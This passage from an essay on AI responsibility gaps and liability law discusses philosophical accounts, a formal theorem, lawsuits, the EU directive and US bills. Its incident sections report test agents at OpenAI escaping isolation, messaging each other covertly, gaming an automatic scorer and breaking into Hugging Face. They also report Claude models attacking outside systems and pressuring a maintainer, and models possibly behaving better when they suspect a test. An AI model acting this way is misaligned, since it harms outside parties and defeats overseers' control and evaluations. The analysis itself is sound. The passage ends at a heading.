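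His conclusion partly undermines the gap. If it is wrong to launch a weapon whose mistakes nobody can answer for, then an officer who knows this and launches it anyway acts wrongly even before it hits anyone.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence* (2021) that people use the term "responsibility gap" for several problems. Suppose a city's driverless bus swerves and injures a pedestrian.

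- There is a *culpability* gap if nobody deserves blame for the swerve.
- There is a *moral accountability* gap if no engineer understands the bus well enough to give the pedestrian an explanation.
- There is a *public accountability* gap if city officials can't explain to voters what happened.
- There is an *active responsibility* gap if nobody thought it was their job to prevent such accidents.

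Only the first of these is about blame. The city could close the other three by keeping good records and appointing someone to watch the buses and answer questions, even if nobody was at fault.

### Replies to Matthias

#### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Step 3 is about predicting particular acts, but people are often held responsible for harm without having predicted the particular act that caused it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it was enough for liability that anybody could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

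An AI developer is often in the workers' position. It can't predict which false statements a chatbot will make tomorrow, but it knows the chatbot will make some.

This reply is weak because it depends on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. "The agent will break into this company on Saturday" is too narrow for anyone to foresee, but "the system will do something bad" is so broad that every developer foresees it, which would make them all responsible for every harm their systems cause. A useful description must be narrow enough to suggest a precaution. For example, a developer who expects agents to try to leave their test environment knows to monitor the ways out of it.

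#### Answering for the gap itself

People can also be responsible for creating a situation in which nobody can be held responsible for what follows. Jiang and Naumov make this idea precise in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), where they count someone as responsible for a bad outcome only if that person could have prevented it no matter what everyone else did.

In one example, 15 kg of a pollutant is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factories A and B each have 20 kg, and A decides first whether to dump it. If A does, the fish die, but A is not responsible by this definition, because B might have killed them anyway. B isn't responsible either, because by then its choice made no difference. But A could have held back, and then B alone would have been responsible for any dead fish. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call *second-order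 responsibility*. They prove that if the harm was avoidable and people act once each in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at some level.

Their less formal example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. The reviewer is to blame if the organiser assigned one, and otherwise the organiser is. Similarly, a company that runs agents overnight without deciding who may stop them has itself created the gap in responsibility.

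The theorem addresses only the half of Matthias's argument that concerns control, though. Both factories know how much pollutant kills fish. A developer who had no idea that a gap would open may still have an excuse.

Other philosophers argue that people should take responsibility even when they were not at fault. Trystan Goetze argues that developers are morally entangled with their systems and should take vicarious responsibility for them, much as a parent apologises for a window their child broke. Daniel Tigard emphasises forward-looking responsibility for correcting the system. Under these proposals, the developer has to respond and the victim has someone to talk to, but the developer is not made blameworthy.

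#### Human organisations have gaps too

Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are a serious problem, because existing institutions can cope with some uncertainty about who is to blame. For example, society allows employers to hire people even though they can't fully predict or control their staff.

When a bank's trader secretly gambles away its money, the trader usually goes to prison. If an AI trading agent does the same, there may be no guilty person. John Danaher calls this a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. How much this matters depends on the purpose of punishment. A fine on the bank can deter future losses as well as punishing a person would, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks wrongdoers should suffer.

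### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, turn the responsibility gap into a mathematical claim. They consider people and AI agents in a feedback loop, where each one's output influences the next. A doctor might correct a diagnostic model, which changes what a treatment model recommends to the doctor. They propose four axioms for assigning responsibility for an outcome:

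- *Attributability*: a party can be responsible only if its action affected the outcome.
- *Foreseeability bound*: a party's share of responsibility can't exceed the probability of the outcome, given its action and what it knew.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one party has more than a trivial share.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are hidden from the supervisor. Let *a* be the lowest result among the AI agents in the loop, and *n* the number of people and agents in it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can then have a foreseeability bound above 1 − *a* for outcomes that the loop as a whole produces. So

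sum of shares ≤ *n* × (1 − *a*).

Completeness requires this sum to be 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. In one of the paper's invented examples, trading agents start with an autonomy of 0.621, just below the threshold. When their autonomy rises to 0.70, the shares can add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least 10 percent of the responsibility can't be assigned to anyone. Better audits don't help unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy.

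The arithmetic is right, but the foreseeability bound is implausible. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The stranger dies. The probability of this was 1/6, so under the axiom the man has at most a sixth of the responsibility, and nobody has the rest. That is absurd, since he is completely responsible. The example contains no AI and no feedback loop, so the axioms already fail for ordinary risk-taking. (Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that arrangements without such loops never have a gap, but their proof takes for granted that the parties' probabilities add up to at least 1.)

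The theorem's use of attributability is also a problem, because it defines everyone outside the loop as having no effect on the outcomes it covers. A manager who decides to connect three agents to a doctor and then takes no further part is outside the loop, so her share is zero. But premise 2 is about decisions like hers. The theorem therefore can't refute the argument from present-day harm, because it leaves out the people whom that argument holds responsible.

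The AI agents, however, are inside the loop and can receive shares of responsibility, which premise 4 forbids. If only humans can take shares and the loop contains one human, she must take all the responsibility, but the foreseeability bound rules this out whenever *a* is above zero. Anyone who accepts premise 4 must therefore reject the bound, at least for people who knowingly run a risk.

Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge some of the theorem's limits. They tested it on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which shows that their model is consistent but not that it describes real systems. They also point out that the impossibility disappears if a group as a whole can be responsible. The theorem does establish that giving each party a share of responsibility no larger than its ability to predict the outcome will leave some harm unassigned.

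### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, each in an isolated environment without access to the internet. Some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The figure is uncertain, because two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had earlier put it at "tens of thousands" across the experiments. After investigating on OpenAI's premises for six days, they reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged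 more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

No person asked for this, and the agents were not seeking money. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents were trying to trick the automatic scorer into passing them anyway, and tried to find out at Hugging Face how it worked. The scorer did not check their work in the way they expected.

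OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its technical report also contains the best evidence against that excuse.

| When | What people at OpenAI did | What somebody there knew |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Rewarded agents for completing tasks, including some they completed by breaking out of bounds | That models often cheat; reviewers found these particular cases only later |
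| Before the test | Switched off some safeguards and let some agents work far longer than customers can | That safeguards would hide what the models could do |
| 27 June | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | That agents in the test were exchanging messages and reaching into other parts of the network |
| 5–6 July | Shut down an internal service, rebuilt it and fixed the weakness they had found | That agents had taken control of the service |
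| 7 July | Resumed this kind of testing | The same |
| 20 July | Stopped the test after a new alert | That the agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face |

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July that it was responsible.

Before May, OpenAI could reasonably say that it hadn't expected agents in separate environments to find one another. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. By 7 July, staff also knew that agents had taken over an internal system. They couldn't have predicted that Hugging Face would be the next victim, but they could have expected more agents to try to leave the test environment. That expectation was specific enough to suggest a precaution, such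 as not restarting the test until they understood what had happened.

OpenAI can reply that it did take a precaution, since it fixed the weakness and the agents then used a different one that nobody had known about. But the agents were looking for weaknesses, in a test designed to measure how good they were at finding them, so fixing one was a poor reason to expect them to stay inside.

The problem of many hands also affects what "OpenAI knew" means. The on-call staff who investigated on 27 June knew about the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't appreciate its existence or significance in early July. Perhaps no individual had enough knowledge to deserve much blame. But an organisation decides how its staff report such things. In June, the responders let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules, and now expects responders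 to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious warning is a false alarm.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and a large company gets many alerts that mean nothing. The independent investigation covered neither the earlier incidents in training nor OpenAI's handling of events, so most of the evidence about who knew what comes from the company itself. In *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal alleges that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit. Wijk and colleagues agreed to let OpenAI remove non-public information, but report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

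The gap in public accountability was the easiest of the four for OpenAI to close. The company published a detailed account within about five weeks of disclosing the incident, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on that account to report that training may have reinforced the behaviour. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to the Senate hearing, according to the senator who chaired it.

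### Paul Ohm's test and the requirement of intent

At that hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that any long report on the incident, with "AI agent" replaced by "OpenAI employee", "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

Ohm's test is a good way to show that the conduct was serious, because breaking into another company's computers doesn't become trivial when software does it. But if 700 employees had done this, prosecutors would have charged the employees and would have had to show separately that the company was guilty. With AI agents, prosecutors have nobody to charge in the first step. Replacing "AI agent" with "faulty software" would also make the same report read like an account of an industrial accident. The test persuades people who already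 think an agent resembles an employee, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have asked the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the company connected its agents to the break-in only a week after it ended. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not rely on this statute as it stands.

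A prosecutor might try to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to do this when deciding what a bank knew about its customers' cash withdrawals. But even if a court combined everything people at OpenAI knew on 10 July, OpenAI would have known only that its agents might break out, not that they were about to enter a particular company's systems.

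Krook describes a future case that involves even more people. A user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent pursues it through a crime. It hires people online for small jobs that look innocent, so none of them knows about the crime. Legally, neither the agent nor any of the humans has a guilty mind.

This is a real gap in criminal law. Criminal courts require intent for good reason, since a conviction can send a person to prison. But a lack of intent doesn't mean the company should owe the victim nothing, and Ohm himself suggested that state negligence and product liability claims might be possible.

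### The lawsuit

On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer-crime statute, which also allows civil lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the central allegation, that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused somebody or something to access them. LASST is not asking for damages but wants a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". As of early October, no court had ruled on it.

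LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The complaint invokes AB 316, California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The words about *causing* access are more useful to LASST, because they could cover a company that ran the agents without directing them.

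LASST's case therefore depends on the events of May to early July. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew the agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. OpenAI will presumably answer that it knew about trouble inside its own network and had dealt with it. The court may also ask why LASST is the one suing, since the agents broke into Hugging Face. AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which fits a victim better than an advocacy group.

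### Anthropic's incidents and the British replay

Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude models have left tests. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

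The configuration error is only part of the explanation. A person who fires what she believes is a stage gun is not a murderer, and whoever loaded it has more to answer for. But Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, whereas the agents at OpenAI tried to disguise their cheating from the automatic scorer.

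The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July. It was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, as it should have if the model had attacked only because it thought the target was imaginary. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. The configuration made the attack possible, but a correct description of the situation would probably not have prevented it. Part of the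 cause was the model's behavior, which depends on the training its developer chose.

OpenAI's experiments suggest that some configuration choices matter a great deal. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task. The rate could drop by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This is compatible with the British testers' result, because they added one fact about the target, while OpenAI changed the model's instructions and tools.

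The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less, which suggests that developers can still influence such behaviour. But the newer models' output also included more statements that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when a situation looks like a test, and that part might not carry over to ordinary use.

Anthropic and the institute both contributed to the British incident, since Anthropic trained the model and the institute chose the settings and ran it.

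### Whether repetition makes such harm foreseeable

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, argues that only the first company whose agents carried out such a break-in could say it hadn't known they might. He thinks a company that lets it happen after a second, third or fourth case is acting knowingly. Models from Meta and Google have also been involved in these break-ins, so every large developer has now had notice.

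He is right about foreseeability. A developer that gives a capable agent a hacking test next year can't claim that an escape was unimaginable, and a court could fairly ask what it did to prevent one. This answers Matthias for that kind of harm, because a developer can know that an agent needs watching without being able to predict its next step.

Whether a company acted "knowingly" is harder to decide. Suppose one test in a hundred ends in a break-in, and a company runs 300 tests a year. The probability of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The company can be nearly certain that *some* break-in will happen and still be right to think that each test will probably go well. Judges have been reluctant to treat such general knowledge as guilt, as the Supreme Court was in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the case about the Istanbul nightclub attack. Running many tests therefore strengthens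 a claim that a company was careless more than a charge that it meant to break in.

Repetition also supports the weak reading of the argument, on which humans are responsible for the harms of today's systems. As a kind of harm recurs, people learn more about it and the gap shrinks. Repetition gives less support to the strong reading, on which only humans can ever be responsible. Each new ability can produce a first case that nobody had reason to expect, and experience with older abilities may not help people predict it. Holding humans responsible for those first cases as well requires a rule that doesn't depend on fault.

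The incidents raise another problem for premise 4. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, report that those that joined the attack on Hugging Face realised it was out of bounds and unethical. They could apparently have declined to join. If responsibility required only control and knowledge, these agents would come closer to meeting the conditions than anyone at OpenAI did.

A supporter of the weak reading has to say what else the agents lacked, and the obvious candidate is moral autonomy. The British replay offers some evidence that they lacked it, since the model's statements about harm had so little influence on what it did. But people also do things they believe are wrong, and we blame them for it. The supporter can add that blame would achieve nothing here. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and stopped training it, as one would withdraw a dangerous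 product. It could not have made the agents apologise in a way that mattered to Hugging Face, and only people at the company could change how the next test ran.

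## Liability rules: fault, defective products and strict liability

The conclusion of the argument from present-day harm is that developers and deployers should be liable. This leaves open whether they should pay only when they were careless, only when their product was defective, or whenever their system hurts somebody. The choice of rule determines what a victim has to prove and affects how much a company gains by preventing the harm.

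Suppose a company sells an AI system that controls the boilers in apartment blocks. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that the system will let a boiler overheat and start a fire, which would cost the residents $20 million. Separate sensors that cut off the fuel would lower the chance to 0.5 percent and would cost the company $200,000 a year to fit and test.

### What the residents would have to prove

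#### Negligence

To win a negligence claim after a fire, the residents must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss. Most of the argument is usually about reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. For the sensor, what matters is how much of the expected loss it removes:

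(2% − 0.5%) × $20,000,000 = $300,000.

The expected harm is more than the $200,000 the sensor costs, so leaving it out is negligent. If the sensor cost $350,000, the company could leave it out without being negligent, and residents whose homes burned down would get no compensation.

Juries rarely see figures like these. They mostly hear what other companies do and what experts recommend. This is a problem for AI because, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out, norms of reasonable safety practice are still emerging. The legal scholar Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

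The residents may not need to understand the model to show fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the circumstances alone. A boiler that heats up until the building catches fire is a similar case. It is harder to infer fault from a wrongly refused loan, because from the outside it looks the same as a rightly refused one.

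Suppose the company fits the sensor and a fire starts anyway. The company took reasonable care, so it owes nothing. The residents bear the remaining risk, an expected loss of $100,000 a year (0.5 percent of $20 million). Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the same problem for AI agents. If reasonable care can't eliminate the danger to outsiders, negligence may be the wrong framework.

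#### Vicarious liability

*Vicarious liability* means being legally responsible for someone else's wrong, usually an employee's. If the company's technician carelessly leaves the sensor unplugged, the residents have to prove that he was careless and that he was doing his job, but not that any manager did anything wrong.

This doesn't help them if the software made the mistake, because software, unlike an employee, can't commit a legal wrong. If courts judged the software by the standard of a careful human, the residents would only have to show that a competent boiler operator would have noticed the temperature, which is much easier than finding a fault in the company's testing.

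#### Product liability

*Product liability* is a manufacturer's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. The residents would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed them. The defect could be in manufacture (for example, one building received a corrupted copy of the software), in design, or in the instructions and warnings.

American lawyers often call this liability strict, which is misleading when the complaint is about design. In many states, courts use the safer-design test from the social media feed cases, comparing costs and benefits much as Hand did. Under that test, the boiler system is defective without the sensor but probably not once the sensor is added, and the residents would then again get nothing for the remaining fires.

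#### Strict liability

Under *strict liability* in the full sense, the company pays even if it was careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a pet tiger, whose owner is responsible in many places if it hurts anyone. The residents would only have to show that the rule covers boiler software and that the software caused the fire.

The table gives the company's average yearly cost under each rule, counting both the sensor and the compensation.

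| Rule | Without the sensor | With the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $200,000 |
| Negligence | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Strict liability | $400,000 | $300,000 |

The company has good reason to fit the sensor under either negligence or strict liability. Under strict liability it must also pay the remaining $100,000, which can affect whether it sells the system at all. If the system earns $250,000 a year before these costs, the company makes $50,000 under negligence and loses $50,000 under strict liability.

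Strict liability also makes premise 3 unnecessary for compensation. The residents are compensated even if nobody had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame. Those who want the law to express blame will find this unsatisfying, since a company pays the same whether it did everything right or took no precautions.

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that they should treat advanced AI the same way, because some of the risk it creates for digital infrastructure can't be fully mitigated. Courts usually ask whether an activity stays highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. A hacking test with the safeguards switched off might meet both conditions. But chatbots with hundreds of millions of users are common,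 and so is software that controls boilers, so strict liability for most AI products would need a new statute.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people converse with invented characters. One of the chatbots he talked to was modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Setzer killed himself in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company.

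The company argued that the app was a service rather than a product, and that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, she accepted that the app could be a product because the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. One alleged defect was that the app did not confirm users' ages. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech.

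The distinction between design and expression works well for an age check. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that tells a lonely boy it loves him, because the company's design choices affect the user mainly through the chatbot's words. In the Los Angeles case about Instagram and YouTube, the judge rejected the product liability claims, so it is far from settled whether software that talks to people or shows them content counts as a product.

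Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. The case is good evidence that a victim's family can get such a claim past the first stage, but it can't be used to estimate how often families would win.

### When the company can't pay

Suppose the boiler company has only $5 million in assets. If a fire costs the residents $20 million, they can collect at most $5 million. The company's expected payment is therefore $100,000 without the sensor (2 percent of $5 million) and $25,000 with it. Fitting the sensor saves the company $75,000 but costs $200,000, so the company has no financial reason to fit it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the *judgment-proof problem*.

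Stricter rules don't solve this problem and can make it slightly worse. Under negligence, fitting the sensor frees the company from liability, so the sensor pays for itself once the company has more than $10 million to lose. Under strict liability, the company must still pay for fires the sensor doesn't prevent, so the sensor is worthwhile only if the company has more than $13.3 million to lose. A company with $12 million would therefore fit the sensor under negligence but not under strict liability.

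Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. A court still has to approve the sale. Six awards the size of the $6 million verdict in Los Angeles would exceed the bid. Lenders with collateral are paid before people with injury claims, and the buyer in a bankruptcy sale can often take the business without its old liabilities.

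The bankruptcy better illustrates how victims can go uncompensated than how a company might neglect safety. Nothing shows that the lawsuits caused it, or that the company skimped on safety because it expected never to pay. When Sewell was using the app, the company had a great deal to lose. But money can leave a company before victims bring their claims. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, hire its founders and buy out its investors.

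Compulsory insurance would help. If the boiler company had to insure itself for the full $20 million, a fair premium would be about $400,000 without the sensor and $100,000 with it. The $300,000 saving would make the sensor worth buying however poor the company was, provided the insurer checked whether the sensor was installed.

An AI agent without an owner has no company behind it to insure or sue. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability can't reach such agents, and proposes a credit system for AI. Lenders want to be repaid, so they would impose some of the discipline that liability imposes on companies, but only on agents that need credit.

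### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024 to replace one from 1985. It will cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. (Free and open-source software that people develop outside any commercial activity doesn't.)

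The manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness, but the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer that still controls the product through updates can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale.

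Proof is where the new rules help victims most. A resident whose home burned down could first show the court enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court could then order the boiler company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and temperature logs, with protection for trade secrets. It would have to *presume* a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
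- The product broke mandatory safety rules that were meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If the resident establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind that such defects typically cause, the court presumes causation too. If the technology is so complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, the resident need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, attorney-client privilege protected the results of the vendor's bias tests. European countries keep their own rules on legal privilege, so a manufacturer there could still try to keep its test results privileged by having its lawyers run the tests.

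The directive also gives the manufacturer a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, so its liability is not fully strict. This resembles the knowledge condition in premise 3, but the test is whether experts anywhere could have discovered the defect, so a company gains nothing by not looking. National governments may remove the defence for certain kinds of product.

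Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. The preamble says that purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. The directive therefore doesn't cover many of the harms that supporters of the argument care about.

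| Harm | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Defective boiler software burns down a resident's home | Yes |
| A defective companion app causes a teenager's clinical depression | Yes |
| A biased credit score leads a bank to refuse a loan | No, discrimination and financial loss |
| A fraudster with a cloned voice takes $5,000 from a grandmother | No, financial loss |
| An AI summary falsely connects a publisher to a scam | No, financial loss, and the publisher is a company |
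| AI agents break into a company's computers | No, the victim is a company |

The directive also focuses on manufacturers. A deployer is liable only if it substantially modifies the system or also has another role, such as importer. The Dutch tax officials who demanded that parents repay years of benefits would not have been liable under it.

Victims outside its scope can still rely on their national laws, including discrimination law and ordinary negligence, but they generally get no help proving their claims.

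#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law to provide that help, the AI Liability Directive, which covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached a duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's behavior. A rejected job applicant would still have had to prove both the breach and that the system's output caused her rejection.

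The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that on 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a "big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it junk and make the manufacturer pay. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

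The new Product Liability Directive will treat an AI system that burns down a house much like a phone charger that does the same, but it doesn't cover refused loans, stolen savings or harm to companies. Both comparisons overlook this gap. The AI Act doesn't fill it, because it sets duties and fines but gives victims no right to compensation. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, and a rule about products on the market fits such an incident poorly.

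### Proposals in the United States

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent does damage, or how careful a developer has to be. Anthropic warns that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

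The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be liable for other people's misuse of their tools and Congress would avoid open-ended liability. The research group LawAI told senators that existing law does too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. If Congress adopted the framework without passing safety rules, the grandmother could recover nothing from the voice service, even if it had ignored obvious signs of fraud.

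Congress has three main liability proposals before it or in preparation.

| Proposal | Whom it would affect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers of any AI system; deployers in some cases | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Introduced in the Senate around 1 October 2026 |
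| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers whose agents cause harm | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |

None of them appears to have reached a vote by early December 2026.

#### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* is the broadest. It would let victims sue in federal court, and a developer would be liable if the victim proved careless design, a careless failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had "exercised all possible care". To prove careless design, the residents in the boiler example would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, such as the sensor. They would not have to show this if the design was manifestly unreasonable.

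Several provisions of the bill bear on premise 3. It defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product, so a developer couldn't argue that an emergent behaviour wasn't part of the design. Courts could infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. A product could be defective if it was dangerous under foreseeable misuse, and courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18.

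The bill also covers more types of loss than the European directive, because it includes financial and reputational injury and severe emotional distress. Victims, the Attorney General and state attorneys general could all sue. Contract terms that unreasonably limit the developer's liability would be unenforceable.

Deployers would face less liability than developers. They would be liable in the same way only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and a court would have to dismiss other deployers from the case if the developer was present and able to pay. This would protect a small landlord who bought boiler software in good faith. It would also protect a large organisation that uses a sound model carelessly, though victims might still sue the organisation under state law. In several of the worst cases, including that of the Dutch tax administration, the deployer's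 decisions caused much of the harm.

If the developer is insolvent or out of reach, however, the deployer would have to pay in its place, which is one answer to the judgment-proof problem. This would be hard on the landlord, but it would give every buyer a reason to ask whether its supplier is insured. It would not have helped Character.AI's victims, because that company was both developer and deployer.

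#### The two bills on agents

The AI Agent Accountability Act is a response to this year's break-ins. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking. At a September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said of AI agents that "they're a product", and that people who make them recklessly should be responsible for the damage (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

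It would do so by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that protects companies today because it requires intent. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of it. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

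For developers this is close to a negligence standard, and every large developer now knows that its agents can hack. The standard looks reasonable for awarding compensation, but using it to imprison people would be much more severe than present law, since someone who merely should have known could become a criminal. Lawmakers could keep the developer standard for civil claims and require at least recklessness for criminal liability.

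According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties need this help most because they lack the contract that a customer can rely on. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

#### What OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute propose

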